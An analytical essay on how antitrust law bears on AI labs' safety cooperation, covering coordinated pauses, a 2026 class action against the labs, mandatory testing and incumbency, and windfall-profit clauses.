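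A joint pause looks like a restriction of output, since the labs promise one another not to develop or release products. Courts have sometimes declined to condemn such restrictions automatically because they had little experience of the arrangement or because the product could not exist without cooperation. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams must agree on some rules to offer games at all. The NCAA, the college sports body that had set the limits, still lost. A lab could plausibly argue that judges have no experience of AI safety pauses, but it would struggle to argue that its product depends on one, since it has sold chatbots for years without any agreement on pace.

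Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete for a job on price. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to inferior and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the law because so many products can kill if badly made.

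The engineers' ban was much cruder than a well-designed pause would be. It was permanent and covered simple projects as well as complicated ones. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a test, because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have bought nothing from the labs. But in rejecting the engineers' defence, the Court held that judges should not weigh such fears against competition at all, and that reasoning applies to larger dangers too.

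### Why a safety pact resembles a cartel

The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma between labs A and B also fit two cement makers deciding whether to hold back production. If both hold back, prices stay high and each earns 4. If only one secretly expands, it takes the other's customers and earns 6, while the other earns 0. If both expand, each earns 2.

Cartels often collapse because members cheat or new firms enter the market. Inspectors who could confirm that every lab was keeping to an agreed pace would therefore make both safety agreements and cartels more durable.

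The payoffs include only the two firms, so they can't be used to tell a cartel from a safety agreement. Cartels and safety agreements differ in how they affect everyone else. Suppose, with invented figures, that two labs with 20 million subscribers between them agree to delay their next models by six months.

- Competition would have cut the subscription price by $5 a month. Without it, subscribers pay the labs an extra $600 million.
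- The new models would have been worth another $5 a month to each subscriber. Waiting for them costs subscribers a further $600 million.
- The labs use the time to fix a flaw in their AI agents. This cuts the chance of a cyberattack that would cost hospitals, banks and other outsiders $100 billion from 3% to 1%, so the expected damage falls by $2 billion.

| | Higher prices | Later models | Lower risk | Total |
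|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | +$0.6bn | 0 | 0 | +$0.6bn |
| Subscribers | −$0.6bn | −$0.6bn | 0 | −$1.2bn |
| Outsiders | 0 | 0 | +$2.0bn | +$2.0bn |
| Everyone | 0 | −$0.6bn | +$2.0bn | +$1.4bn |

Society as a whole gains $1.4 billion, but the subscribers lose $1.2 billion, and antitrust law exists largely to protect customers like them. The outsiders gain most, but a court might disregard their gain. Economists call effects on people outside a transaction externalities. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how to govern advanced AI, argues that markets handle externalities poorly and that the most serious AI risks are externalities.

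Now suppose the flaw is harder to fix, and the chance of an attack falls only to 2.5%. Outsiders then gain $0.5 billion and society as a whole loses $0.1 billion, but the labs still gain $0.6 billion. Because the labs earn the same whether or not the pause makes anyone safer, their support for it is not evidence that it works. Even if the executives are sincere, someone without a share in the gain has to measure the risk.

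The example assumes that the delay is profitable. If the new models would have brought in more than $600 million in extra profit, the delay would leave the labs worse off, and the agreement would look less like a cartel. But the labs could not remove the suspicion by promising one another to keep prices down, because the Supreme Court held in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982) that an agreement among competitors on maximum prices is also illegal per se.

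### Four versions of coordinated pausing

The most developed plan for a joint pause is *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. The developers then study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume work only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

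Under Alaga and Schuett's design, labs pause when a test finds danger and resume once there is evidence of safety. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter instead proposed a fixed term of at least six months, regardless of test results. The test-based design is easier to defend against the charge that it is a cartel, because labs that only wanted higher prices would have no reason to wait for a failed test before pausing.

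Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

- *Voluntary pausing.* Labs promise nothing, but the public presses them to stop when a model fails. The legal risk is low because there is no agreement.
- *A pausing agreement.* Labs sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to tell one another about failures and to pause when the contract requires it. This carries the highest risk, as a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output and condemn it automatically.
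- *A mutual auditor.* Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor. It promises to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that a rival's has. One lab's failure still cuts another's output, but an independent auditor and objective tests would help the labs argue for the rule of reason.
- *A legal requirement.* The government orders the pause, and labs that obey are not conspiring.

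Apart from a government order, a voluntary pause carries the least legal risk, but it also does the least to address the race. A lab that pauses this way may end up with the 0 in the payoff table. Labs would trust a pause more if it included firm commitments, notice of failures, verification and consequences for leaving, but Felstead points out that these features also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

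Separate contracts with an auditor might not solve this problem. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers, even though each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple. A shared auditor would need to show that it applied a safety test rather than carried messages between competitors.

METR already fills part of this role, since it assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. But neither company has announced that it will stop work if METR finds a dangerous capability in the other's models. Such a promise would turn two separate assessments into a coordinated pause and create most of the legal risk.

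In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to human-level AI and to assist it, with details to be settled in "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the help. Felstead therefore thinks that carrying out the promise might amount to an illegal agreement to restrict output.

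### Felstead's proposals for a safe harbour

Felstead doesn't think most safety cooperation is illegal. Courts would probably allow labs to test one another's models or share incident reports. He worries that the labs' lawyers will advise against it anyway, because even a defensible agreement can bring years of litigation. State attorneys general can sue when the federal government chooses not to, and private plaintiffs can claim *treble damages*, or three times what they lost. In the invented example, subscribers who lost $1.2 billion could recover $3.6 billion, six times what the labs had gained.

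Evidence that this fear has stopped useful work is limited. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The companies used only models already on sale, and Felstead suggests that they may have feared scrutiny from regulators if they went further. They may equally have wanted to keep unreleased technology from a competitor.

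A safe harbour is a rule that tells companies in advance which conduct is protected. Felstead's 2025 paper surveys four ways to create one.

- *Amend the law on joint research.* The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees qualifying ventures the rule of reason, and those that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. It does not cover agreements that restrict output. Felstead would add an exception for pauses tied to a specific danger, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.
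- *Exempt the sharing of safety information.* A 2015 law already lets companies exchange information about cybersecurity threats without antitrust liability. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an equivalent for frontier AI, under which federal agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.
- *Issue new guidelines.* The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could explain which kinds of safety cooperation they accept. Their previous guidelines on collaboration between competitors dated from 2000, and they withdrew them in December 2024.
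- *Review individual plans.* Labs could describe a proposed arrangement to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond.

Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Republican Senator Banks and Democratic Senator Schiff backed a narrow bill in July 2026 to give labs an antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats. The exemption could help labs learn from each other's accidents, but it would not protect an agreement to slow down.

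Guidelines would be quicker than legislation. In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public whether to replace the guidelines they had withdrawn, according to the Mercatus Center comment. Reviving the old text would do little for frontier labs. Under it, the agencies presumed collaborations lawful if, for example, the partners together held no more than a fifth of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. An agreement among all the leading labs would fail both tests, so the agencies would have to write a safe harbour specifically for AI safety. Even then, private plaintiffs could sue, and a later administration could reverse the policy.

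Only the amendment to the 1993 act is aimed at pauses, and it too has a gap. The act requires courts to consider all relevant factors "affecting competition". A pause that qualified would not be automatically illegal, but a judge might still follow *Professional Engineers* and refuse to consider how much safer it made the public. To protect a pause reliably, Congress would also have to require courts to consider safety.

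### The labs' request

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver for conversations. Law360 later reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. These requests are very different, because labs can probably already discuss how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but an agreement on how fast to improve their models could be illegal per se.

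Two days after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not need an exemption or new legislation before starting work. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Some antitrust lawyers agree that the labs have room to cooperate. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they can do more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection and oversight. If he is right, the case for a waiver that covers only conversations is weak. The case for protecting an actual slowdown is stronger because a slowdown carries more legal risk, but that protection would also be much easier to abuse.

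### *Buist v. Anthropic*

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the class action that followed. Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Elon Musk's Grok models. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* identifies the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California.

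The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for products that competition keeps improving, so if the main suppliers agree to improve them more slowly, subscribers get less for their money even at the same price. The alleged harm is the one in the example's "later models" column.

The plaintiffs' evidence is all public, which is unusual for a conspiracy case. The complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and they allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite the July letter from AI company employees, which mentioned the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the labs knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as proof of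 intent.

An agreement can be illegal even if it is public, as the engineers' ban was when they published it in their code of ethics. But the plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just that rivals behaved alike. Musk and Demis Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay only in general terms, without naming a speed limit, a start date or anything that a lab would stop doing.

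Lehane's statement is better evidence than the July letter, because it shows that three of the companies were working together in private. A judge would want to know what they discussed, since common safety tests would be fairly easy to defend and a shared release schedule very hard. The letter asked the government for help, and the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together, even for measures that would reduce competition.

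The plaintiffs will also have trouble proving a loss. By early December, no public evidence showed that any lab had slowed down, and subscribers cannot easily recover damages for a slowdown that did not happen. They could still seek an injunction against a future slowdown, because an injunction requires only a threat of harm.

The plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down by itself. According to the Associated Press, they accept that each company may put safety first, but say the law forbids the "shortcut" of agreeing to do so together. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. They don't object to a request for an antitrust exemption either.

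The plaintiffs share much of the safety advocates' fear of AI but reject agreements between companies as the remedy. They do not say that the labs invented the danger, and their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

The subscribers' alternative is "individual accountability" in a competitive market. This is unconvincing by itself, because competition already discourages labs from slowing down alone. Accountability would have to make racing more expensive, for instance by making labs pay for damage to outsiders. The left critics who want the FTC to hold labs liable are proposing something like this, but a ruling for the subscribers would not be enough to bring it about.

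News reports had mentioned no ruling in the case by early December. Even if the suit fails, it may make labs more guarded, because their lawyers now know that a public reply to a rival's essay can be cited in a complaint. If executives then discuss pacing only in private, outsiders will find it harder to tell safety work from collusion.

### Hanley and Rao's alternative

Hanley and Rao published their attack on the exemption in October, after the suit had begun. They reject the exemption but accept talks between companies as a stopgap, and they propose a way to structure those talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

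Antitrust law allows labs to talk without an exemption as long as they avoid commercial matters. Felstead lists the subjects most likely to cause trouble, including future prices, release dates and customers' data. Labs should also avoid any understanding that one will serve businesses while another serves consumers. They could still compare testing methods and warn one another about accidents. Agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI would be legally risky, so without an exemption the government would have to set any joint limit.

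The evidence that the request was a ruse is mixed. Altman and Lehane made clear that the labs could begin talking without a waiver, and the request apparently expanded from covering conversations to covering a full slowdown. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake, and Karpf observed that it was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. But Felstead had described the legal danger of a joint pause months before Amodei's essay. The class action then showed that the danger was real, at least in the sense that someone would sue, even if the labs also had selfish reasons for wanting protection.

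In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the contributing antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another objected even to letting agencies weigh safety against competition, partly because of the *Professional Engineers* decision and partly because agencies might then start weighing other fashionable social goals. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination because they feared a "slippery slope" without clear rules.

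### Where the left and right part

The Trump administration's suspicion sounds much like the left's. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were asking for "barriers to entry" that would protect their position. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

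Ferguson's argument is stronger than an objection to the exemption alone because it also considers the rules. A cartel that restricts output is vulnerable to new competitors, but costly rules could keep them out while an exemption let the existing firms cooperate. The argument holds only if the rules would burden newcomers more than the leaders, which depends on how legislators write them.

Other conservatives were blunter. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes the demand "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Republican Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

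The left and the administration disagree about what should happen once the government has refused an exemption. Trump rejected calls for regulation, called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and wants American labs to stay ahead of China. For him, refusing an exemption helps to keep the labs competing. In the New Republic article *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but is equally opposed to leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Now Institute wants clear rules that prevent harm, instead of relying only on antitrust cases brought afterwards. One of the Chamber's contributors also preferred regulation in advance, so this view is not confined to the left.

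A law requiring every frontier lab to slow down would remove much of the antimonopoly left's cartel objection, because public officials would set the terms instead of competitors, but it would not satisfy Ferguson, who distrusts the regulations as well as the exemption. Hawley fits neither camp neatly, since he opposes the exemption but co-sponsored a 2025 bill to make developers submit advanced AI systems for federal evaluation.

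## Mandatory testing and the charge that it protects incumbents

A law that restrains every lab avoids most of the cartel objection, but it may still protect the leading firms from challengers. Companies that ask for regulation have faced this suspicion since at least May 2023, when Sam Altman urged a US Senate subcommittee to license the most capable AI systems. Controlplane Labs' *They Asked for Regulation* lists his proposals as a federal licensing agency, mandatory safety tests and independent audits.

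OpenAI was the leading lab at the time and could expect to get a licence more easily than most. But if it had wanted costly rules to keep challengers out, it would probably have welcomed them when a legislature proposed some. Instead, within fifteen months Altman was lobbying against a safety provision in a California bill, SB 1047. Brennan, Kak and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, recall this in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* and conclude that the industry's support for regulation was superficial and faded as Washington turned against it. They are accusing the industry of insincerity more than of trying to entrench itself.

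OpenAI returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with a blueprint for a federal framework, and Anthropic published its own plan the same month. The policy analyst Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that disclosure had been the right demand while the risks were unclear, but that governments now needed binding rules. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) supplies the details.

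The rules would cover developers that build models taking more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to hire an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report and publish a review. Developers would choose their own evaluators, at least at first. Anthropic recognised that some would look for a lenient one, so it suggested that a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. No such safeguard applied to the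 embedded evaluators that labs voluntarily admitted that autumn.

Anthropic was less definite about the power to block a release, and offered legislators a menu. In one version, the agency could act only if:

- a developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator lacked independence or skill;
- the evaluator lacked time or access; or
- the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards in use.

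The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic also suggested requiring the agency to go to court first and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The plan would reduce the reward for racing, but it would not limit how fast labs develop models, since none of these remedies would stop a lab from training its next one.

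Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. That accusation can mean that compliance costs too much for small firms, that a leading lab has written the rules to suit itself, or that some companies get powerful models before their competitors do.

### The cost of complying

Suppose, with an invented figure, that tests, reports and evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year. A firm with revenue of $100 million would spend 20% of it on compliance, while a firm with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1%. The small firm might have to raise its prices, give up or sell itself to the large one. A size threshold like Anthropic's changes the picture:

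| Yearly AI revenue | Share spent with no threshold | Share spent with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |
| Just over $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The smallest firm now pays nothing. A firm that has just outgrown the exemption bears the heaviest burden. It pays forty times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does, which gives it some reason to stay small. Legislators could reduce this problem by charging for evaluations in proportion to revenue. At 0.1%, the firm at the threshold would pay only $500,000. Anthropic suggested a common industry fund to keep evaluators independent, but such a fund could also spread the cost in this way.

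Some start-ups would lose the exemption because of how much they spend. A company that earned $100 million but spent $1 billion of its investors' money on research would be close to the limit. The $20 million would be 20% of its revenue but only 2% of its research budget, and the share of the research budget is a better guide to whether the rules would stop it from competing.

This is the basis of the safety advocates' other reply, that training costs far more than compliance. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2026), Sarah Myers West of AI Now told the Senate that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend about $700 billion that year, mostly on data centres. $20 million is about 0.003% of that. West was warning about financial risk, but her figures suggest that anyone who can afford to compete at the frontier can afford the tests.

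The reply works less well for developers just behind the frontier. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), Goldstein and Salib, who both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, argue that training the world's best model is enormously expensive but that matching it six months later is cheap. If they are right, a $20 million test could cost a follower more than its training run did, and only the size threshold would protect it.

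The threshold therefore reduces safety, because a small company could release a model about as dangerous as the best models of six months earlier without testing it. Anthropic said that governments might eventually need a threshold based on capabilities, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. But a capability threshold would cover such a company only if it also replaced the revenue and spending conditions, and the small firm would then have to pay the 20% again.

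### What a privacy law did to market concentration

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data, provides some evidence on how regulation affects concentration. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how websites responded when enforcement began on 25 May 2018. Their sample was the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, more than 27,000 in all. Throughout 2018 they visited these sites while appearing to browse from France, and recorded which outside vendors each used for advertising, hosting, audience measurement and other services.

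| Change since before enforcement | One week later | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | None |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | None |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in concentration. Johnson and his co-authors suggest that customers may prefer a large vendor because its product is better or because it seems more likely to comply with the law.

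The study shows that a rule can favour the biggest firms within days, but it is less clear about what happens later. Websites had been adding vendors for years, so ordinary growth may have hidden a lasting effect, and the researchers had no clean control group. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors because breaking the rules seemed safe. The researchers did not observe prices, so they could not tell whether the surviving vendors exploited their position.

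GDPR applied to vendors of all sizes, whereas Anthropic's plan would exempt small developers. The plan would also put legal duties on developers rather than on their customers, so customers would have less reason to drop a small supplier. But a hospital might still prefer a lab that had passed federal tests to a start-up that had never taken them. An exemption saves the start-up money but leaves it without a certificate, so a law might also need to let small firms volunteer for subsidised tests.

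Penalties could also reduce competition. GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, and Johnson and colleagues found that sites with a small share of European visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share. They suspect the sites with a small share had little to gain in Europe and a lot to lose. Anthropic also wants penalties to grow with worldwide revenue, and a foreign lab with few American customers might respond by leaving the American market.

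### Rules that suit their author

Anthropic already did much of what it wanted the law to require, such as publishing system cards, which describe its models, and having METR review a risk report, so complying would take it little extra work. Its largest rivals would be almost as well prepared, since they published their own safety policies and model reports. The law would be more likely to hurt a newcomer with a different approach to safety, which would have to produce documents designed around another company's approach.

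Amodei has seen the danger of rigid rules at Anthropic. He wrote that if the company fixes its safety requirements in advance, 95% of the effort can end up going to requirements that matter little. A company can rewrite its policy when this happens, but a law is much harder to change.

Legislatures do seem to favour rules that companies already follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of American state bills and foreign rules, found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones resembling industry practice became law. Such a law may still be useful because it prevents backsliding of the kind Anthropic showed in February, but it will not require much of the labs that inspired it.

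Brennan and colleagues fear that weak rules will also crowd out strong ones. They cite facial recognition. In 2019, as campaigners demanded bans on police use, several technology companies began to say they supported regulation. Washington state then passed a Microsoft-backed law that made audits optional and left the police free to use the technology. This is a good example of capture, but it does not show that the law hurt Microsoft's competitors.

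Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends supervised, enforceable standards for AI and cites the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers as a precedent. That code was meant to protect the public, but it once banned engineers from competing on price, which protected their fees.

Brennan, Kak and West were criticising an earlier proposal by Amodei, which centred on disclosure. They worried that Congress would adopt it and stop states from going further. The 2026 plan partly meets this objection. Anthropic now says that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal regime is at least as strong as the plan's strongest measures. It also says that complying with the federal regime should not protect a company from lawsuits.

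Some safety advocates want to give the companies less influence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that there are no standards if companies can define safety for themselves. Under its plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the government would examine developers itself, supervise private verifiers and eventually assign a verifier to each developer for each type of risk. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises. Hadfield argues for such "regulatory markets" in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). She devised the scheme with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Clark's role is a reason to let someone else write the evaluators' standards, though it does not make the scheme a bad idea.

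### Project Glasswing and the value of early access

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to more than 40 companies that maintain important software and infrastructure, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and JPMorganChase. The companies were to use it only to find and fix flaws.

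Madhavi Singh, writing in the competition-policy magazine ProMarket, warned that this gave the members an unfair advantage. Google could repair its browser before smaller competitors repaired theirs. The members included the security company CrowdStrike but no smaller security firms. Once the model became widely available, the excluded companies might be easier to attack. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also absent, and Singh could not tell how Anthropic had decided who counted as critical.

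Singh argued that the arrangement might break antitrust law, both through the information the members shared and through a collective refusal to deal with outsiders. The second charge requires that the members agreed to shut others out. They did not if Anthropic alone chose the members, and Singh offers no evidence that they helped choose. Information sharing is a more practical worry, since engineers who meet to discuss flaws could also discuss products.

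Singh also relayed the suspicion that the secrecy was a marketing gimmick, recalling that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 as too dangerous and that the predicted harms never came. That precedent is weak evidence about a model that had found flaws in every major operating system and browser. Withholding the model also helped people outside the project, because anyone who uses those products benefits when their makers fix the flaws.

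The head start was fairly short. Anthropic released the first public model of the same class in June, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder. The company said its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so outsiders may not have received everything the members had. Singh wrote within weeks of the launch, which was too early to show that any excluded company had lost business.

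Glasswing was voluntary, but a testing law could make similar arrangements more common. If an agency blocks a general release, the obvious compromise is to offer the model to a few trusted customers. Anthropic's plan would require a system card only for models on general release, although its regular risk reports would cover restricted ones.

Singh proposes that such groups ask the Justice Department to review their plans. The department could limit how long the exclusive access lasts and what members may share. It dealt quickly with similar requests from medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A testing law could go further by requiring labs to publish their criteria and admit competing companies on equal terms.

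### More public control or less regulation

Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), written with AI Now and the privacy group EPIC, warns that regimes based mainly on audits "further empower industry leaders" and overburden small businesses. The three groups instead want simple prohibitions on practices such as predictive policing, along with vigorous enforcement of existing law and support for people who sue over harm from AI.

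They also want companies to prove that a system is not harmful before releasing it, and they cite drug approval as a guide, though not an exact model. This fits awkwardly with their complaint about audits. By their own account, drug companies spend billions a year on research and development, and only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval. If a $20 million test protects incumbents, a similar approval process for AI would protect them much more.

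The AI Now Institute's answer is to attack the incumbents' larger advantages directly. In *A Roadmap for Action*, it proposes structural separation, which would bar companies from owning businesses at different stages of the same supply chain. Cloud companies could not make foundation models, Big Tech would have to sell its cloud businesses, and chip designers could not invest in AI developers. Google, for example, could no longer both build Gemini and rent computers to Gemini's rivals. The institute also wants to ban the biggest cloud companies from investing in or partnering with competitive AI start-ups.

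Separation might slow the race by ruling out deals that fund it, such as Nvidia's $100 billion investment in OpenAI, which West described to the Senate. Accountable Tech and its partners also argue that cloud companies rush out unsafe products to keep their early lead. But independent labs would still compete with one another, and if separation worked as intended there would be more of them. More companies would then have to trust one another for a joint slowdown to work.

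Market conservatives doubt that there is a monopoly to break up. Barnett (2026) sees little basis for antitrust intervention in generative AI at this stage, partly because developers usually work with several large platforms and the platforms compete with one another. Goldstein and Salib, who are not arguing against safety rules, also advise against antimonopoly measures for now, because the prospect of some market power encourages companies to innovate. On this view, the main danger is that the government will create a barrier that does not exist now.

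Ball (2025), a fellow at several market-oriented think tanks, proposes voluntary certification. Private bodies overseen by the government would certify developers, who would then be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. No small firm would have to pay for a certificate, but a firm without one could face lawsuits that its certified rivals avoided, and these might cost it more than $20 million. The scheme would also weaken liability, the remedy that many left critics prefer.

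The disagreement is about what keeps challengers out. At the frontier, it is mostly the price of computing power, which supports AI Now's focus on who owns it. Just behind the frontier, where training is cheaper, a badly designed rule could matter more, and the conservatives have the better case there.

The Trump administration chose voluntary testing in an executive order of June 2026. It finalised the framework's details in August but kept them secret. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* says this secrecy united both sides of the regulation debate in opposition. Secrecy is a particular problem for challengers, who cannot check whether officials are treating them like the leading labs. Organisations on the left and right asked the administration to publish the framework, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The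 article also reports that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute three months after calling for mandatory tests.

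## Windfall clauses, profit caps and benefit sharing

Mandatory tests make racing more expensive but don't limit the winner's profits. A few safety advocates, and for a time OpenAI, tried to reduce those profits through promises to give part of them away. Such promises barely raise the cartel objection, because they don't commit labs to producing less. They are mainly relevant to the profit-motive objection, which they answer only if they reduce what a lab gains by racing now. Sharing profits later may do a lot of good, but it won't slow the race if labs still gain as much by racing.

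### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI firms promise to donate a rising share of any extraordinarily large profits. It compares a firm's yearly pre-tax profit with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and treats profits above roughly 1% of gross world product as a windfall. Its illustrative schedule works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its bracket. The dollar figures below assume a gross world product of $120 trillion, about today's level.

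| Share of gross world product | Profit in dollars | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1–10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| 10–100% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A firm earning $500 billion a year would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the remaining $380 billion. Its bill would be $3.8 billion, less than 1% of its profit, and would change by only $50 million if gross world product were $115 trillion or $125 trillion. A firm earning $2.4 trillion, or 2% of gross world product, would owe about $251 billion, roughly a tenth of its profit.

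When O'Keefe and his co-authors wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only existing company with profits above the first bracket, and they found no company in history that had reached the 20% rate. They included the 1% bracket so that firms would get used to paying. A firm that had paid small sums for years would also find it harder to claim later that the promise did not bind it.

Signing a windfall clause would be voluntary, but courts could then enforce it as a contract, unlike the White House pledges. The company would sign with a "distributor", an organisation that receives and spends the money. Shareholders might sue the directors for giving away profits. O'Keefe and colleagues expect such a suit to fail in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, because courts there should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to the share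 options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were probably reasonable pay at the time, although they later brought him more than $5 billion.

They left open who should get the money. A distributor could give equal amounts to every country or every person, or start with the poorest. Cash for everyone is easy to defend as fair, but the charity evaluator GiveWell had found that preventing malaria does more good per dollar. The public might trust distributors it had elected, while firms would be more willing to sign if they had some say in the spending.

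### How much a levy has to take before it slows a race

As an invented example, suppose two labs are competing, and the winner will earn $500 billion a year and the runner-up $50 billion. Racing raises a lab's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, which is worth on average 20% of the $450 billion difference, or $90 billion a year. Racing also costs the lab $30 billion a year in accidents, lawsuits and lost customers, but this is less than the gain, so any lab in this position would race.

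If both labs sign the windfall clause, the winner owes $3.8 billion and the runner-up owes nothing. The gain from racing then falls from $90 billion to $89.2 billion, which is still almost three times what racing costs.

In general, racing pays as long as

*q* × (*W*(1 − *t*) − *L*) > *D*

where *q* is the extra chance of winning, *W* the winner's profit, *t* the share of it that the winner gives away, *L* the runner-up's profit and *D* the cost of racing. With the numbers above, the two sides are equal when *t* is 60%, because the winner then keeps $200 billion. A higher rate would make pacing the better choice, and so would a cap that let the winner keep less than $200 billion.

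As the prize grows, a levy's rate has to rise to stop the race, while a cap can stay the same. If the winner stood to earn $2.4 trillion, the levy would have to take about 92%, but the cap could remain at $200 billion. The 2020 schedule would take only a tenth, leaving the winner with about $2.15 trillion and giving the lab a far stronger reason to race than it had for the smaller prize with no clause at all.

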